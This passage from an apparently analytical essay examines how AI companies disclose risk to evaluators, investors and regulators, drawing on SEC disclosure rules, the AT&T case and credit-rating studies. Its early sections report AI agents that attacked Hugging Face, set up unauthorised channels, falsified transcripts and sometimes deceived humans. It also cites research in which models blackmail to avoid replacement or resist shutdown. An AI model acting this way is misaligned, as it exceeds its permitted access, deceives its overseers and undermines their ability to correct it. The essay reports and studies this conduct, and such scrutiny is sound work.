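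Forlini also found that OpenAI's technical report omits the prompt given to the agents, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this. METR had asked about the instructions and reported that they clearly told agents to use only the intended weakness. This makes a careless prompt a less likely cause of the attack, but the public has only a description of the wording. Forlini noted that the report also leaves out the striking messages between agents that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. This omission did little harm, because OpenAI printed a number of messages in its blog post the same day.

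### Two reports that do not vouch for each other

METR's report does not confirm OpenAI's, although the two came out together. METR said that it had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and that checking the claims in that report or in the Black Hat talk was outside its scope. OpenAI, by contrast, read several drafts of METR's report and wrote that the assessment had informed its own analysis.

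METR therefore did not test some of OpenAI's most reassuring claims. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also wrote that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for customers. These claims may be right, but they describe what would have happened under other conditions, and OpenAI ran the tests after the fact on its own models. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers and so was not in the same position as an investigator who can publish.

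Hugging Face, the victim, provides the best independent check on part of OpenAI's account. It had its own logs and published its own account in late July, and Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's, with specific code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. Outsiders can compare the two companies' descriptions of what happened on Hugging Face's servers, but there is no second set of records for events inside OpenAI, including the warnings it missed in May and June.

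### The price of goodwill

METR explained in a footnote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. It worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. It admitted that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive claims and conclusions. It also praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data on request.

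The admission in METR's footnote suggests the report is probably gentler than it would otherwise have been, since a wish to keep companies cooperative would normally soften a report. Readers can't tell how much gentler because METR did not identify the judgment calls, so I think it would be too generous to treat the footnote as harmless.

 Still, the published report contains plenty that is uncomfortable for OpenAI, including the number of agents and the falsified transcripts.

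Commenters on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, thought the investigation was too constrained because METR had no access to the model behind most of the attack. METR therefore could not rerun the agents with one condition changed to see what had caused their behaviour. OpenAI told METR that it had locked the model away from its own researchers as well, which explains the restriction, but METR still could not run such tests. METR's account of the agents' motives is based on what the agents wrote while they worked.

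The same critics called it unacceptable that METR had used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, since that model had taken part in the attack. METR raised this problem itself, but it had only six days to review over a thousand very long transcripts and could not have done so by hand. It noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. METR saw no case of the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. This most weakens METR's findings that something was rare or absent, such as its finding that attempts to deceive humans were rare. Positive findings are safer because investigators can check them against the transcripts. Another commenter defended OpenAI, saying it had twice invited the team back for more information.

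Some people want outside investigations that don't depend on a company's invitation. In the LessWrong thread *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, commenters debated whether the authorities should subpoena METR, or OpenAI directly. A subpoena to METR might produce its private drafts, which would show exactly what changed before publication. It might also lead every AI company to stop giving METR information that investigators would want. Subpoenaing OpenAI directly would avoid much of that harm, and OpenAI has the complete records.

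### Three dismissals

Investigators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been inclined to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. This claim was broader than anything METR's transcripts could show, and METR was able to publish it.

OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which may have made such employees harder to find. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accuse the company of putting its own interests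 before safety. In a letter, they wrote that they feared its messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company that shares confidential information with outsiders needs rules about who may share what, and an employee can break those rules with good intentions. A company could also enforce such rules selectively against people whose views it dislikes. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policies, and how OpenAI had treated similar contacts before.

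If OpenAI's version is true, staff who brief evaluators are safe if they use approved channels and respect the limits on sensitive information, but if the researchers' version is true, someone whose job includes talking to METR can lose that job over how they did it. Employees who can't tell which version is true have good reason to act as if the researchers are right, because people rarely lose their jobs for saying too little to an evaluator. Staff will probably answer the question they were asked, through the approved channel, and not volunteer related facts that are awkward for the company.

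This would be hard for an evaluator to detect because a cautious answer can still be true. Clear written rules would help, particularly if they listed what employees may share without asking and ruled out punishment for honest mistakes. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo includes a list of pre-approved employees, which protects the people on it but also lets the company influence which employees an evaluator hears from.

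## What AI companies tell investors about risk

Investors get private briefings too, but little of what companies tell them becomes public. The best evidence is a few quotations from a pitch deck that Anthropic used in 2023 and the prospectuses that Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, published in 2026. A prospectus describes a company to people who might buy its shares. OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so it has no prospectus to compare with its system cards. The deck and two prospectuses are too little evidence to show how the whole industry talks to investors.

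### Anthropic's pitch in 2023

The news site TechCrunch obtained the pitch deck Anthropic was using in spring 2023 to raise its Series C funding round. In it, Anthropic said it planned to build a model called "Claude-Next", ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time, and would need to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reproduces that part of TechCrunch's report. AIwire (2023) quotes the deck's claim that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

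Anthropic's public statements that year had a different emphasis. In March it said it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up AI progress. When it announced the $450 million round, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of products that "put safety at the frontier". In July, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported Anthropic's argument that it could not lead on safety without building advanced models itself.

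A company could sincerely hold all these views, because if a few developers are going to gain a permanent lead, a careful one has a reason to be among them. By "anyone", Anthropic may have meant only newcomers, in which case it could have planned to keep level with OpenAI without pushing the frontier forward. If it meant OpenAI as well, it was describing a race that it intended to win. The deck refers to "companies" in the plural, which slightly favours the first reading. Either way, investors heard much more than the public did about the benefits of getting ahead, and the public learned what the deck said only through a leak.

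### Drafts that become public

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which includes the prospectus, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In August its finance chief, Krishna Rao, answered would-be investors' questions at meetings in San Francisco, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*. Reuters saw the prospectus in September, Anthropic published it on 26 October, and the shares began trading on 19 November.

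AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that SEC procedures require a company to publish its confidential draft filings at least 15 days before the road show, the meetings at which it markets its shares. Outsiders can then compare what the company first told the regulator with what it later told everyone. They can't make this comparison with Anthropic's risk reports, because the full versions that METR reads stay private.

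Anthropic kept its most alarming warnings in the public version of its IPO filing. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported from the September version that models might "resist shutdown" and behave in ways "resembling blackmail". Both warnings also appear in the public filing in October, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Risk factors, the section of a prospectus on what could go wrong, took up about 80 of 261 pages (31%) in September and 93 of 335 (28%) in October, though the pages may not have been counted in quite the same way.

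SpaceX wrote in its confidential draft that inquiries into sexualised AI images could lead it to lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", as The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported in April. SpaceX also kept that phrase in its *S-1/A#2*, a later public version. The confidential draft, SpaceX's *DRS*, is now online too, so anyone can check the rest.

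These matches cover only a few passages that reporters picked because they were striking. They are also to be expected from companies that knew their drafts would become public. Companies have less reason to be consistent in a private document that will never come out.

### The same danger in a prospectus and a safety report

Anthropic's warning about blackmail corresponds to findings in its own research. In experiments described in its *Agentic misalignment*, models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Anthropic wrote that the exact scenarios were unlikely to occur in the real world, but that the risk of similar ones would grow as people used models more widely. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, it concluded that its concerns about the model's behaviour did not amount to "a major new risk" (quoted in Belshaw's *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to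 read*). In 2026, it called the risk from misaligned actions by Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models" (quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*).

The prospectus sounds much worse than these safety publications, but it doesn't contradict them. Anthropic told investors that such behaviour could happen, which is compatible with almost any probability. SpaceX states explicitly in its own filing that the past events it mentions don't indicate how likely similar events are.

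The two accounts are closer on whether models can tell that they are being tested. Anthropic told investors in the September version that this was a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, it had already reported in the Opus 4.5 system card that the model's awareness of tests rose steadily during reinforcement learning. According to the same article, Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought of both Mythos and Opus 4.7, and raised this as a significant concern in both system cards. The safety documents give more detail on this subject than the warning to investors does, and they are no more reassuring.

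Anthropic also warned investors that someone might inadvertently disable its automated safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. This had already happened, in the eleven-month lapse of its biological filters. Describing a past failure as a future possibility can mislead investors. In 2021 a US appeals court let shareholders pursue a lawsuit accusing Alphabet, Google's parent company, of presenting privacy and security risks as hypothetical after it had found a flaw in its social network, Google+. Anthropic is in a better position than Alphabet was because it had disclosed its failure publicly two months before it published the prospectus.

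Prospectuses and risk reports differ most in how they treat unknown dangers. In a passage quoted by The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic warned investors that it might not discover some capabilities until after it had deployed a model. A prospectus can stop at that warning, but in its August risk report Anthropic also had to estimate the risk from what it had missed. It argued that the risk outside the eight pathways it had analysed was low. A critic in *AI hallucinating misleading information* was unsatisfied because Anthropic seemed to be arguing only that it had tried its best to think of pathways. The warning to investors somewhat supports this criticism, since a company that may overlook a model's abilities may also overlook ways for the model to cause harm.

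### Why the prospectus sounds worse

Companies write risk factors largely to protect themselves. If the share price collapses, shareholders may sue over a danger the company failed to mention, while listing an extra danger does the company little harm. A safety report has nearly the opposite purpose, because the company has to argue that the risk is low enough to keep developing and selling the model. The same people, with the same beliefs, could write both documents honestly and give readers very different impressions of the risk.

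Long lists of risks are standard in such filings, as Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News. Companies can also list AI as a risk without being unusually worried about it. Microsoft and Alphabet added warnings about AI to their annual reports for 2018, mostly in general terms about flawed systems, ethical and legal problems, and damage to their brands. So although Anthropic's list is more than twice as long as SpaceX's, its length is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are.

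Anthropic generally describes risks in starker terms in its prospectus than elsewhere, but human extinction is an exception. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. But it attributed such warnings to researchers and policymakers, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cites Politico. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complained that the subject comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic was downplaying the danger "quite a lot".

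Some of those researchers work at Anthropic. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low but worried about superintelligence that AI systems might help build. An employee's estimate isn't the company's, but someone who read only a warning attributed to "researchers" would not guess that a senior Anthropic employee held this view.

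Before the filing was public, The State of AI noted that if Anthropic understated the danger, its own alignment lead would be on record contradicting it. The article predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of more ordinary business risks, and the company largely did. Anthropic told investors that safety incidents could harm its reputation, prompt regulation and hurt its business. It also warned that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than it could insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

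As thezvi pointed out, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. The probability of extinction therefore barely helps anyone choose between investments, so a prospectus is a poor place to look for a company's full opinion of the worst risks.

### Speed, spending and the option to pause

The tension in the 2023 deck reappeared publicly in 2026. On 4 June, three days after Anthropic announced its confidential draft, its research institute recommended preserving the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. In the September prospectus, Anthropic said that new models drove its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them was "inherent to remaining at the frontier". According to thezvi, the core business plan in the public version is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.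 CBS News reports that Anthropic also warned that models built this way could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate".

itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, set the June paper beside the filing and rejected the charge of hypocrisy. Anthropic can want every developer to slow down together and still plan to keep pace until they do. By thezvi's reading, it made clear in the filing that it would not slow down alone. Someone who had read only the paper on pausing would have learned little about how much Anthropic's business depends on speed, but that information was available to anyone by October. In 2023 it had taken a leak.

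Anthropic gave the public more specific information about safety spending than it gave investors. Wang and Soni found no figure for safety research in the September prospectus, where Anthropic called the returns on such spending unclear. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said publicly that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

### xAI inside SpaceX

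Wang (2026), in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, found that SpaceX was far more cautious about data centres in orbit when describing risks to investors in its confidential draft filing than its chief executive, Elon Musk, had been in public.

In January, xAI announced measures to block requests for sexualised images on its chatbot, Grok. In a later filing, SpaceX told investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carried heightened risks, including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It also disclosed investigations into allegations that people had used its AI products to create sexualised images of children. The announcement and the filing could both be accurate, since the first described a remedy and the second a continuing liability.

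But in one case the public heard a gloomier account of xAI than investors read in SpaceX's filing. In March Musk posted on social media that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. SOC Investment Group, which represents shareholders' interests, complained that SpaceX had left this out of the filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

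### What the law requires

American anti-fraud rules apply to private companies as well as listed ones. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits a company selling shares from making a false statement about a fact that a reasonable investor would consider important, or from leaving out such a fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. An investor or regulator who brings a case must usually also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. In 2018 the SEC used these rules against Theranos, a private company that had deceived investors about its blood tests.

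The rules don't require a private company to tell investors everything it knows. An AI company that said nothing to investors about its safeguards probably wouldn't commit fraud by not disclosing a failure, but it might commit fraud if it praised the safeguards without mentioning the failure.

The standard for a prospectus is stricter, because investors can sue a company over a material error in its registration statement without proving intent. The SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026). Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, shareholders may also sue over a misleading system card if it affected the share price. The risk of lawsuits could make the company's safety documents more accurate, or just more guarded.

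An accurate figure can still mislead investors if they don't know how it was calculated. In September 2026, news reports widely put OpenAI's annualised revenue, roughly its recent monthly revenue times twelve, at $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this was $20 billion too high by OpenAI's usual measure. Sources said the larger figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use OpenAI's models and the cloud company passes on $30, OpenAI's revenue from the sale is $100 when counted in full and $30 by its usual measure. Either method is defensible if the company explains it, but it would be a mistake to compare one company's full sales with another's share of sales. Anthropic's 6% figure for safety research has a similar weakness, since it depends on which work Anthropic counts as safety.

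Regulation Fair Disclosure, the SEC rule that limits what listed companies may tell selected investors before everyone else, generally does not cover private companies. OpenAI can therefore tell one prospective investor about a safety incident and not mention it to another, as long as it misleads neither. Anthropic had the same freedom when Rao met prospective investors in August, but lost most of it in November.

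## Selective disclosure in financial markets

Economists have studied why a company might be honest with one audience and not with another. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) presents a very simple model of the problem. A speaker knows something that two listeners do not, and each listener's reaction affects the speaker. The speaker's claims are "cheap talk", meaning that making them carries no direct penalty and nobody can verify them. Much of what an AI company tells outsiders about its internal evidence is cheap talk in this sense, at least until they can see the data.

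Suppose an AI company knows whether its new model poses a high or a low risk. It gains 3 if an external evaluator acts on the true risk level, perhaps because the evaluator then helps it fix the right problem. It also gains V if the public trusts the model, whether the risk is high or low.

In private, the company tells the evaluator the truth, since it would lose 3 by lying and gain nothing. If it spoke only to the public, it would always claim the risk was low, so a sensible public would ignore the claim. Suppose instead that the company must make one public statement that both audiences hear. If the risk is low, the truth earns both rewards. If the risk is high, admitting it earns 3 and denying it earns V, so the company admits it when V is below 3 and lies when V is above 3.

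When V is 2, the company tells the truth if it has to make its statement publicly. The public gets a truthful account that the company would never have given it separately, and the evaluator loses nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. When V is 5, the company would publicly claim a low risk whatever the truth. Both audiences know this, so they learn nothing from the statement, whereas the evaluator would have been told the truth in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

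A penalty for lying raises the threshold. If a false public statement costs the company 2.5 on average in fines and lawsuits, a V of 5 is worth only 2.5 to a company that lies, and telling the truth is again more profitable. The original model has no such penalty, but adding one shows why the same publication rule might work with enforcement and backfire without it.

Two audiences can also keep a speaker honest when neither could do so alone. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. Suppose a good rating is worth 5 to the firm in good times and 2 in bad times, while low wage demands are worth 2 in good times and 5 in bad times. In private, the firm would always tell the raters it is rich and the union it is poor. A single public claim can win it only one of these benefits, and in both good and bad times the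 truth earns 5 and the lie 2. An AI company that wants investors to think its models are powerful and regulators to think they are weak faces similar temptations.

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, if speaking publicly would stop a speaker from being candid, the speaker tells one audience the truth in private and tells the other nothing useful. A gap between the two accounts may therefore mean that the private briefing is truthful. Forcing the accounts to match could improve the public one or make the private one just as uninformative.

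In this simple model, a company that would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest with both together. That result can fail when the speaker has three possible secrets instead of two. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) found cases of this kind where honest talk is possible in private but not in public. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov) tested a version of the game in the laboratory and found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes what the speaker communicates to the first. But nobody can observe an AI company's V, so the model cannot predict which effect a particular rule would have. Financial markets provide some evidence, because American regulators restricted one kind of private briefing in 2000 and closed an exception to the rule ten years later.

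### A ban on telling some investors first

Until Regulation Fair Disclosure took effect in October 2000, a listed American company could tell a favoured analyst how the quarter was going before it told the public. The SEC received more than 6,000 comment letters on its proposal, mostly from individual investors worried about fairness.

The rule applies when a listed company gives material, non-public information to certain outsiders, mainly brokers, investment advisers, funds, and shareholders who might foreseeably trade on it. The company must tell the public at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, or promptly if it was accidental. The rule does not define "material" and relies on the meaning courts have given it.

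The ban does not apply when a company discloses information to people who owe it a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, bankers and accountants, or to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. Some communications connected with a share offering are also exempt. An AI evaluator that had signed a non-disclosure agreement would fall under the confidentiality exception, so the same rule applied to AI safety would still allow most of METR's briefings. It would mainly restrict companies from giving safety information to outsiders who were free to use it.

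One of the SEC's reasons for the rule does apply to evaluators. The agency worried that companies used information to win or keep the favour of particular analysts. An analyst who depends on private access has a reason to write favourably about the company that grants it, and so does an evaluator, even one that takes no payment.

### AT&T's calls to analysts

The SEC has enforced the rule sparingly, and nearly every case has ended in a settlement, so the evidence rarely comes out in court. It did in the case against AT&T, the telecommunications company. In early March 2016, AT&T learned that customers were keeping their old phones for longer than expected. Its revenue for the quarter was on track to fall more than $1 billion short of analysts' average forecast. That would have been the third quarter in a row that it missed the forecast.

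AT&T briefly considered a formal public filing about the trend but left the matter to its finance chief, who was due to speak at a conference on 9 March. In a webcast, he said he "would not be surprised" if equipment revenue kept falling. When the host asked for figures, he said he could talk only about the period up to the end of 2015.

According to the SEC's complaint (2021), one of AT&T's investor-relations staff told an analyst the same day that the share of customers upgrading their phones would be a record low of 5% or less. Over the next six weeks, he and two colleagues privately called about 20 analyst firms. One of the colleagues presented AT&T's internal numbers as the consensus, telling an analyst that the market expected an upgrade rate of around 5% and a fall of about 18% in equipment revenue. His own records showed that the real consensus was an upgrade rate of 6.4% and a 1.7%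 rise in equipment revenue.

The complaint lists the firms' revenue forecasts before and after the calls. Nineteen firms had published an earlier forecast, all above the $40.5 billion that AT&T eventually reported, with an average of about $41.4 billion. After the calls, the average was about $40.4 billion, and fourteen of the nineteen forecasts were at or below the reported figure. AT&T then beat the official consensus by 0.1%.

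In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. AT&T, Inc*, federal judge Engelmayer (2022) called the evidence that the information was material and non-public "formidable". He thought it a closer question whether the three employees knew this or were reckless about it, and he left that for a jury. He also rejected AT&T's argument that Regulation FD violated its freedom of speech. Kramer Levin's *AT&T and SEC Settle Regulation FD Enforcement Action* describes the decision as one of the few to apply the rule in a contested case.

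The case was settled before it reached a jury. In December 2022, more than six years after the calls, AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million and the three employees $25,000 each, without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2022). AT&T's penalty was the largest in the rule's history, but the company had taken in that much revenue roughly every 20 minutes during the quarter in question.

According to the SEC, AT&T privately gave analysts discouraging figures but gave the public only a vague hint. The private account was more accurate and less favourable than the public one, which is the pattern people suspect at AI companies. AT&T wanted the analysts to lower their forecasts so that it could beat them. A company can have selfish reasons to give outsiders bad news in private, so receiving bad news does not prove that an evaluator is hearing everything.

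The SEC could prove all this because it had the power to obtain records, including analysts' emails sent minutes after the calls and messages in which AT&T's head of investor relations congratulated his staff when a forecast came down. It also had a statistical argument that an outsider could have made. According to Cooley PubCo (2022), the SEC counted 25 quarters since 2006 in which analysts had at first overestimated AT&T's revenue by more than 0.5%. The first quarter of 2016 was the only one in which their estimates ended up below the actual figure.

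If exactly one of those quarters ended that way by chance, the probability that it would be this one is 1 in 25, or 4%. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is if the odd result was what drew the SEC's attention. Still, the method works without access to the phone calls, because analysts publish estimates before and after a private conversation and the company later publishes the actual number.

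### The exception for rating agencies

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) are the closest financial equivalent of AI evaluators. They publish grades that rate how likely companies are to repay their debts. The companies they grade give them confidential information, which S&P has said often includes budgets, forecasts and advance notice of mergers. The agency then summarizes everything in a grade of a few letters, such as BBB, which can inform investors without revealing the details to competitors. An AI evaluator does much the same when it publishes a judgment about risk and withholds the evidence.

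Unlike METR, though, the agencies take payment from the companies they assess.

Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect in October 2000, originally included an explicit exemption for credit rating agencies. Companies could still privately tell the agencies anything relevant to a rating, as long as the agency made the rating public, but they could no longer share the same information privately with stock analysts. If private information fed into ratings, investors should have started to pay more attention to ratings after the rule took effect.

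Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005), in *Informational effects of regulation FD*, found that share prices moved much more in response to credit rating changes after Regulation FD took effect than before, for both upgrades and downgrades. Chakravarty, Chiyachantana and Lee (2008), in *Does the Early Bird Get the Worm?*, used data from 1997 to 2004 to study Moody's "watchlist", which warns that a rating may soon change. They found that prices also reacted more strongly to the watchlist after the rule.

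These are before-and-after comparisons, so other events that affected American companies between 1997 and 2004 could also explain the differences. The collapse of the technology boom and the Enron scandal, for example, may have made investors nervous and more likely to react to any bad news. A second change to the rule allowed a test of the idea in reverse.

### What happened when the exception ended

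After the financial crisis, Congress ordered the SEC to remove the exemption. The SEC's *Removal From Regulation FD of the Exemption for Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) did so, effective 4 October 2010. If ratings had moved prices because they contained confidential information, their effect on prices should have shrunk after that date.

In *Are Bond Ratings Informative?* (2018), Ederington, Goh and colleagues compared the 32 months before the repeal with the 32 months after it. They took S&P's rating changes for American industrial companies and excluded any within a seven-day window around other important company news, which left 991 downgrades and 652 upgrades. For each one, they calculated the share's two-day return minus the market's return. They did something similar for bonds, with a longer window because bonds trade less often.

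| Event | Average price reaction before the repeal | Average price reaction after the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrade, shares | −2.26% | −0.52%, not statistically distinguishable from zero |
| Warning of a possible downgrade, shares | −3.81% | −0.18%, not statistically distinguishable from zero |
| Upgrade, shares | +0.72% | Not statistically distinguishable from zero |
| Downgrade, typical bond | About −0.54% | About −0.41%, still clearly below zero |

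Ederington and colleagues considered three explanations for why ratings move prices. Agencies might have private information, they might be unusually good at analysing public information, or their ratings might matter because regulations stop some investors from holding low-rated bonds. The repeal removed the agencies' private access without affecting their analytical skill, so the drop in the share price reaction points to private information. The regulations stayed in place, which would explain why bond prices kept reacting. Bond prices also reacted more strongly when a rating crossed the line between "investment grade" and "speculative", where the regulations apply, but share prices did not.

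The "before" period ran from February 2008 to October 2010, which included the worst of the financial crisis. A downgrade during a crisis may frighten shareholders more even if the agency has no confidential information. The bond result also rests on a much smaller sample. Of the 915 companies with rating changes, 837 had usable share returns but only 281 had usable bond returns, so a moderate fall in the bond reaction could have gone undetected.

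Ali, Li and Kyung looked at timing instead of prices. In *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), they report that after the repeal, agencies became more likely to issue downgrades within five days of a company's earnings announcement. They attribute this to managers growing more cautious about sharing bad news in private, so that the agencies had to wait for the public figures. On this account, the repeal made downgrades later and less useful, though it was meant to improve ratings. A calmer market wouldn't obviously produce this shift, so the study avoids the main weakness of the price comparison. But Dodd-Frank also made agencies more liable for inaccurate ratings, and an agency that fears lawsuits might wait for published accounts even if the company has told it everything.

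Some of the other evidence doesn't fit so well:

- In Gibson Dunn's *Repeal of Credit Ratings Agency Exemption from Regulation FD* (2010), the law firm, which advises Moody's, argued that companies did not need to change anything. The big agencies were no longer among the outsiders the rule covered, and any others could sign a confidentiality agreement. If companies followed this advice, the agencies lost little or nothing.
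- Marandola and Mossucca (2016), in *When did the stock market start to react less to downgrades*, found that share prices already reacted less to downgrades after a critical SEC report on the agencies in 2003, seven years before the repeal.
- Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2018) found that rating changes became more informative for bond investors after the 2010 law, except for relatively safe securities that are costly to research.

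The studies suggest that ratings probably carried some private information while the exemption lasted, but how much is uncertain. There is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the repeal caused companies to share less. If it did, the reason was probably doubt about what the law allowed, because companies could still lawfully share information under confidentiality agreements. AI companies could react the same way to a vaguely worded transparency law, even if it wasn't meant to affect what they tell evaluators.

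Letter grades also leave out a lot. *The information value of credit rating reports* analyzes the text that agencies publish with their ratings. Shares fell by 3.2% on average over the three days around a downgrade. An unusually negative report (one standard deviation more negative than average) added 1.3 percentage points to the fall, and an unusually positive one reduced it by 1.1. Investors learned a good deal from the explanation that was not in the grade. The same may well be true of evaluators' reports. If so, a company that lets an evaluator publish a verdict but removes the reasons for it is withholding more than it seems.

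### What private access is worth

Private meetings between managers and investors remain legal if managers reveal nothing material, so in theory they should give investors no advantage. Solomon and Soltes (2015) studied one listed company's records of its one-to-one meetings with investors and found that investors who had met its managers made better-informed trades. Bushee, Jung and Miller studied invitation-only investor conferences and found that average trade size rose during the hours when managers were available for private conversations, which suggests that large investors were trading on what they learned.

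These results don't show that the managers broke the law, because an investor who has spent months studying a company may learn a lot from a remark that seems trivial to everyone else, or from how confidently a manager answers. Evaluators have the same advantage over the public. A company could honestly believe that it told METR nothing material beyond its system card and still have changed METR's mind, because METR understood the significance of a minor detail.

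People entrusted with private information can also leak it. Rating agencies consult governments for several days before they change a country's credit rating. *The adverse effects of systematic leakage ahead of official sovereign debt rating*, which covers 1988 to 2012, reports that national share indexes fell abnormally before agencies announced downgrades, even without rumours of a downgrade or general bad news. The falls were larger in countries with weaker institutions. That is what one would expect if officials were leaking information, though some investors may have worked out for themselves that a country was in trouble.

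Banks can also ask borrowers for forecasts and accounts that shareholders never see. Loan files are confidential, which makes it hard to compare what a company tells its bank with what it tells its shareholders, so researchers have mostly studied how shareholders respond when a company announces a loan. Shareholders may treat the loan as an endorsement from a bank that has seen the private figures. *The mitigating effect* cites work by Fields, Fraser and colleagues, who found that these announcements became less informative after the 1980s because more financial information about borrowers was publicly available. This suggests that the public relies less on an insider's verdict when it has better information of its own, but it is only weak evidence on whether borrowers tell banks and shareholders different things.

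### Do disclosure rules silence companies?

Companies often object that they will not share information with anyone if they must also publish it. This is the subversion case in Farrell and Gibbons' model, and opponents of Regulation Fair Disclosure predicted something like it.

In an early study of Regulation Fair Disclosure, Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003) found no reliable sign that the rule left investors worse informed before earnings announcements. After it took effect, companies voluntarily issued considerably more public statements about their future earnings. For ordinary financial forecasts, the rule seems to have moved a good deal of information from private calls into public statements.

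Gomes, Gorton and Madureira found in 2007 that the rule hurt small companies, which lost analyst coverage and had to pay more to raise capital. The effect was stronger for companies with complex information, apparently because a press release could not replace a long private conversation. This is worrying for AI safety, where a single answer about training may need pages of technical context. If the finding carries over, a ban on private briefings would do the most damage where evaluators are most useful.

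The rating-agency studies give the objection some further support. Ali, Li and Kyung think that companies held back negative information in particular, because managers can hope that next quarter's results will outweigh it. A rule that discourages private briefings may therefore leave evaluators with less information and a more favorable view of the company.

According to *Credibility and market feedback* (2026), several studies have found that when companies must publish more precise information, investors do less research of their own. Managers then learn less from share prices and make worse investment decisions. Similarly, outsiders who receive a detailed safety report from an AI company might analyse the report instead of testing the model. That would have been a mistake with Claude Opus 4.6, because METR's own tests supported the conclusion better than Anthropic's report did.

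The rule's design probably limited its chilling effect. The SEC said that companies would not be liable for arguable mistakes about whether something was material, and its enforcement director promised not to test the rule's outer limits. The confidentiality exception also let companies discuss sensitive matters lawfully. The objection is therefore strong against a rule that would make companies publish everything they tell evaluators, but weak against one that protects confidential briefings and requires a truthful public account of the main risks.

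### Safety has no share price

Financial researchers rarely see the private conversations they study. They infer that a conversation contained information if a price moved or an investor made money afterwards. Outsiders have no comparable evidence when an AI company briefs an evaluator such as METR. METR may become much more or much less worried, but outsiders learn this only if METR says so, and the company may have some control over what METR publishes.

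A publicly traded AI company's share price reflects its expected profits, and safety is only one influence on those. Suppose METR discovered that a new model could do most of its developer's research by itself. Investors might push the developer's shares up because it would progress faster, even though the finding meant a catastrophe was more likely, so the rising price would be evidence of danger.

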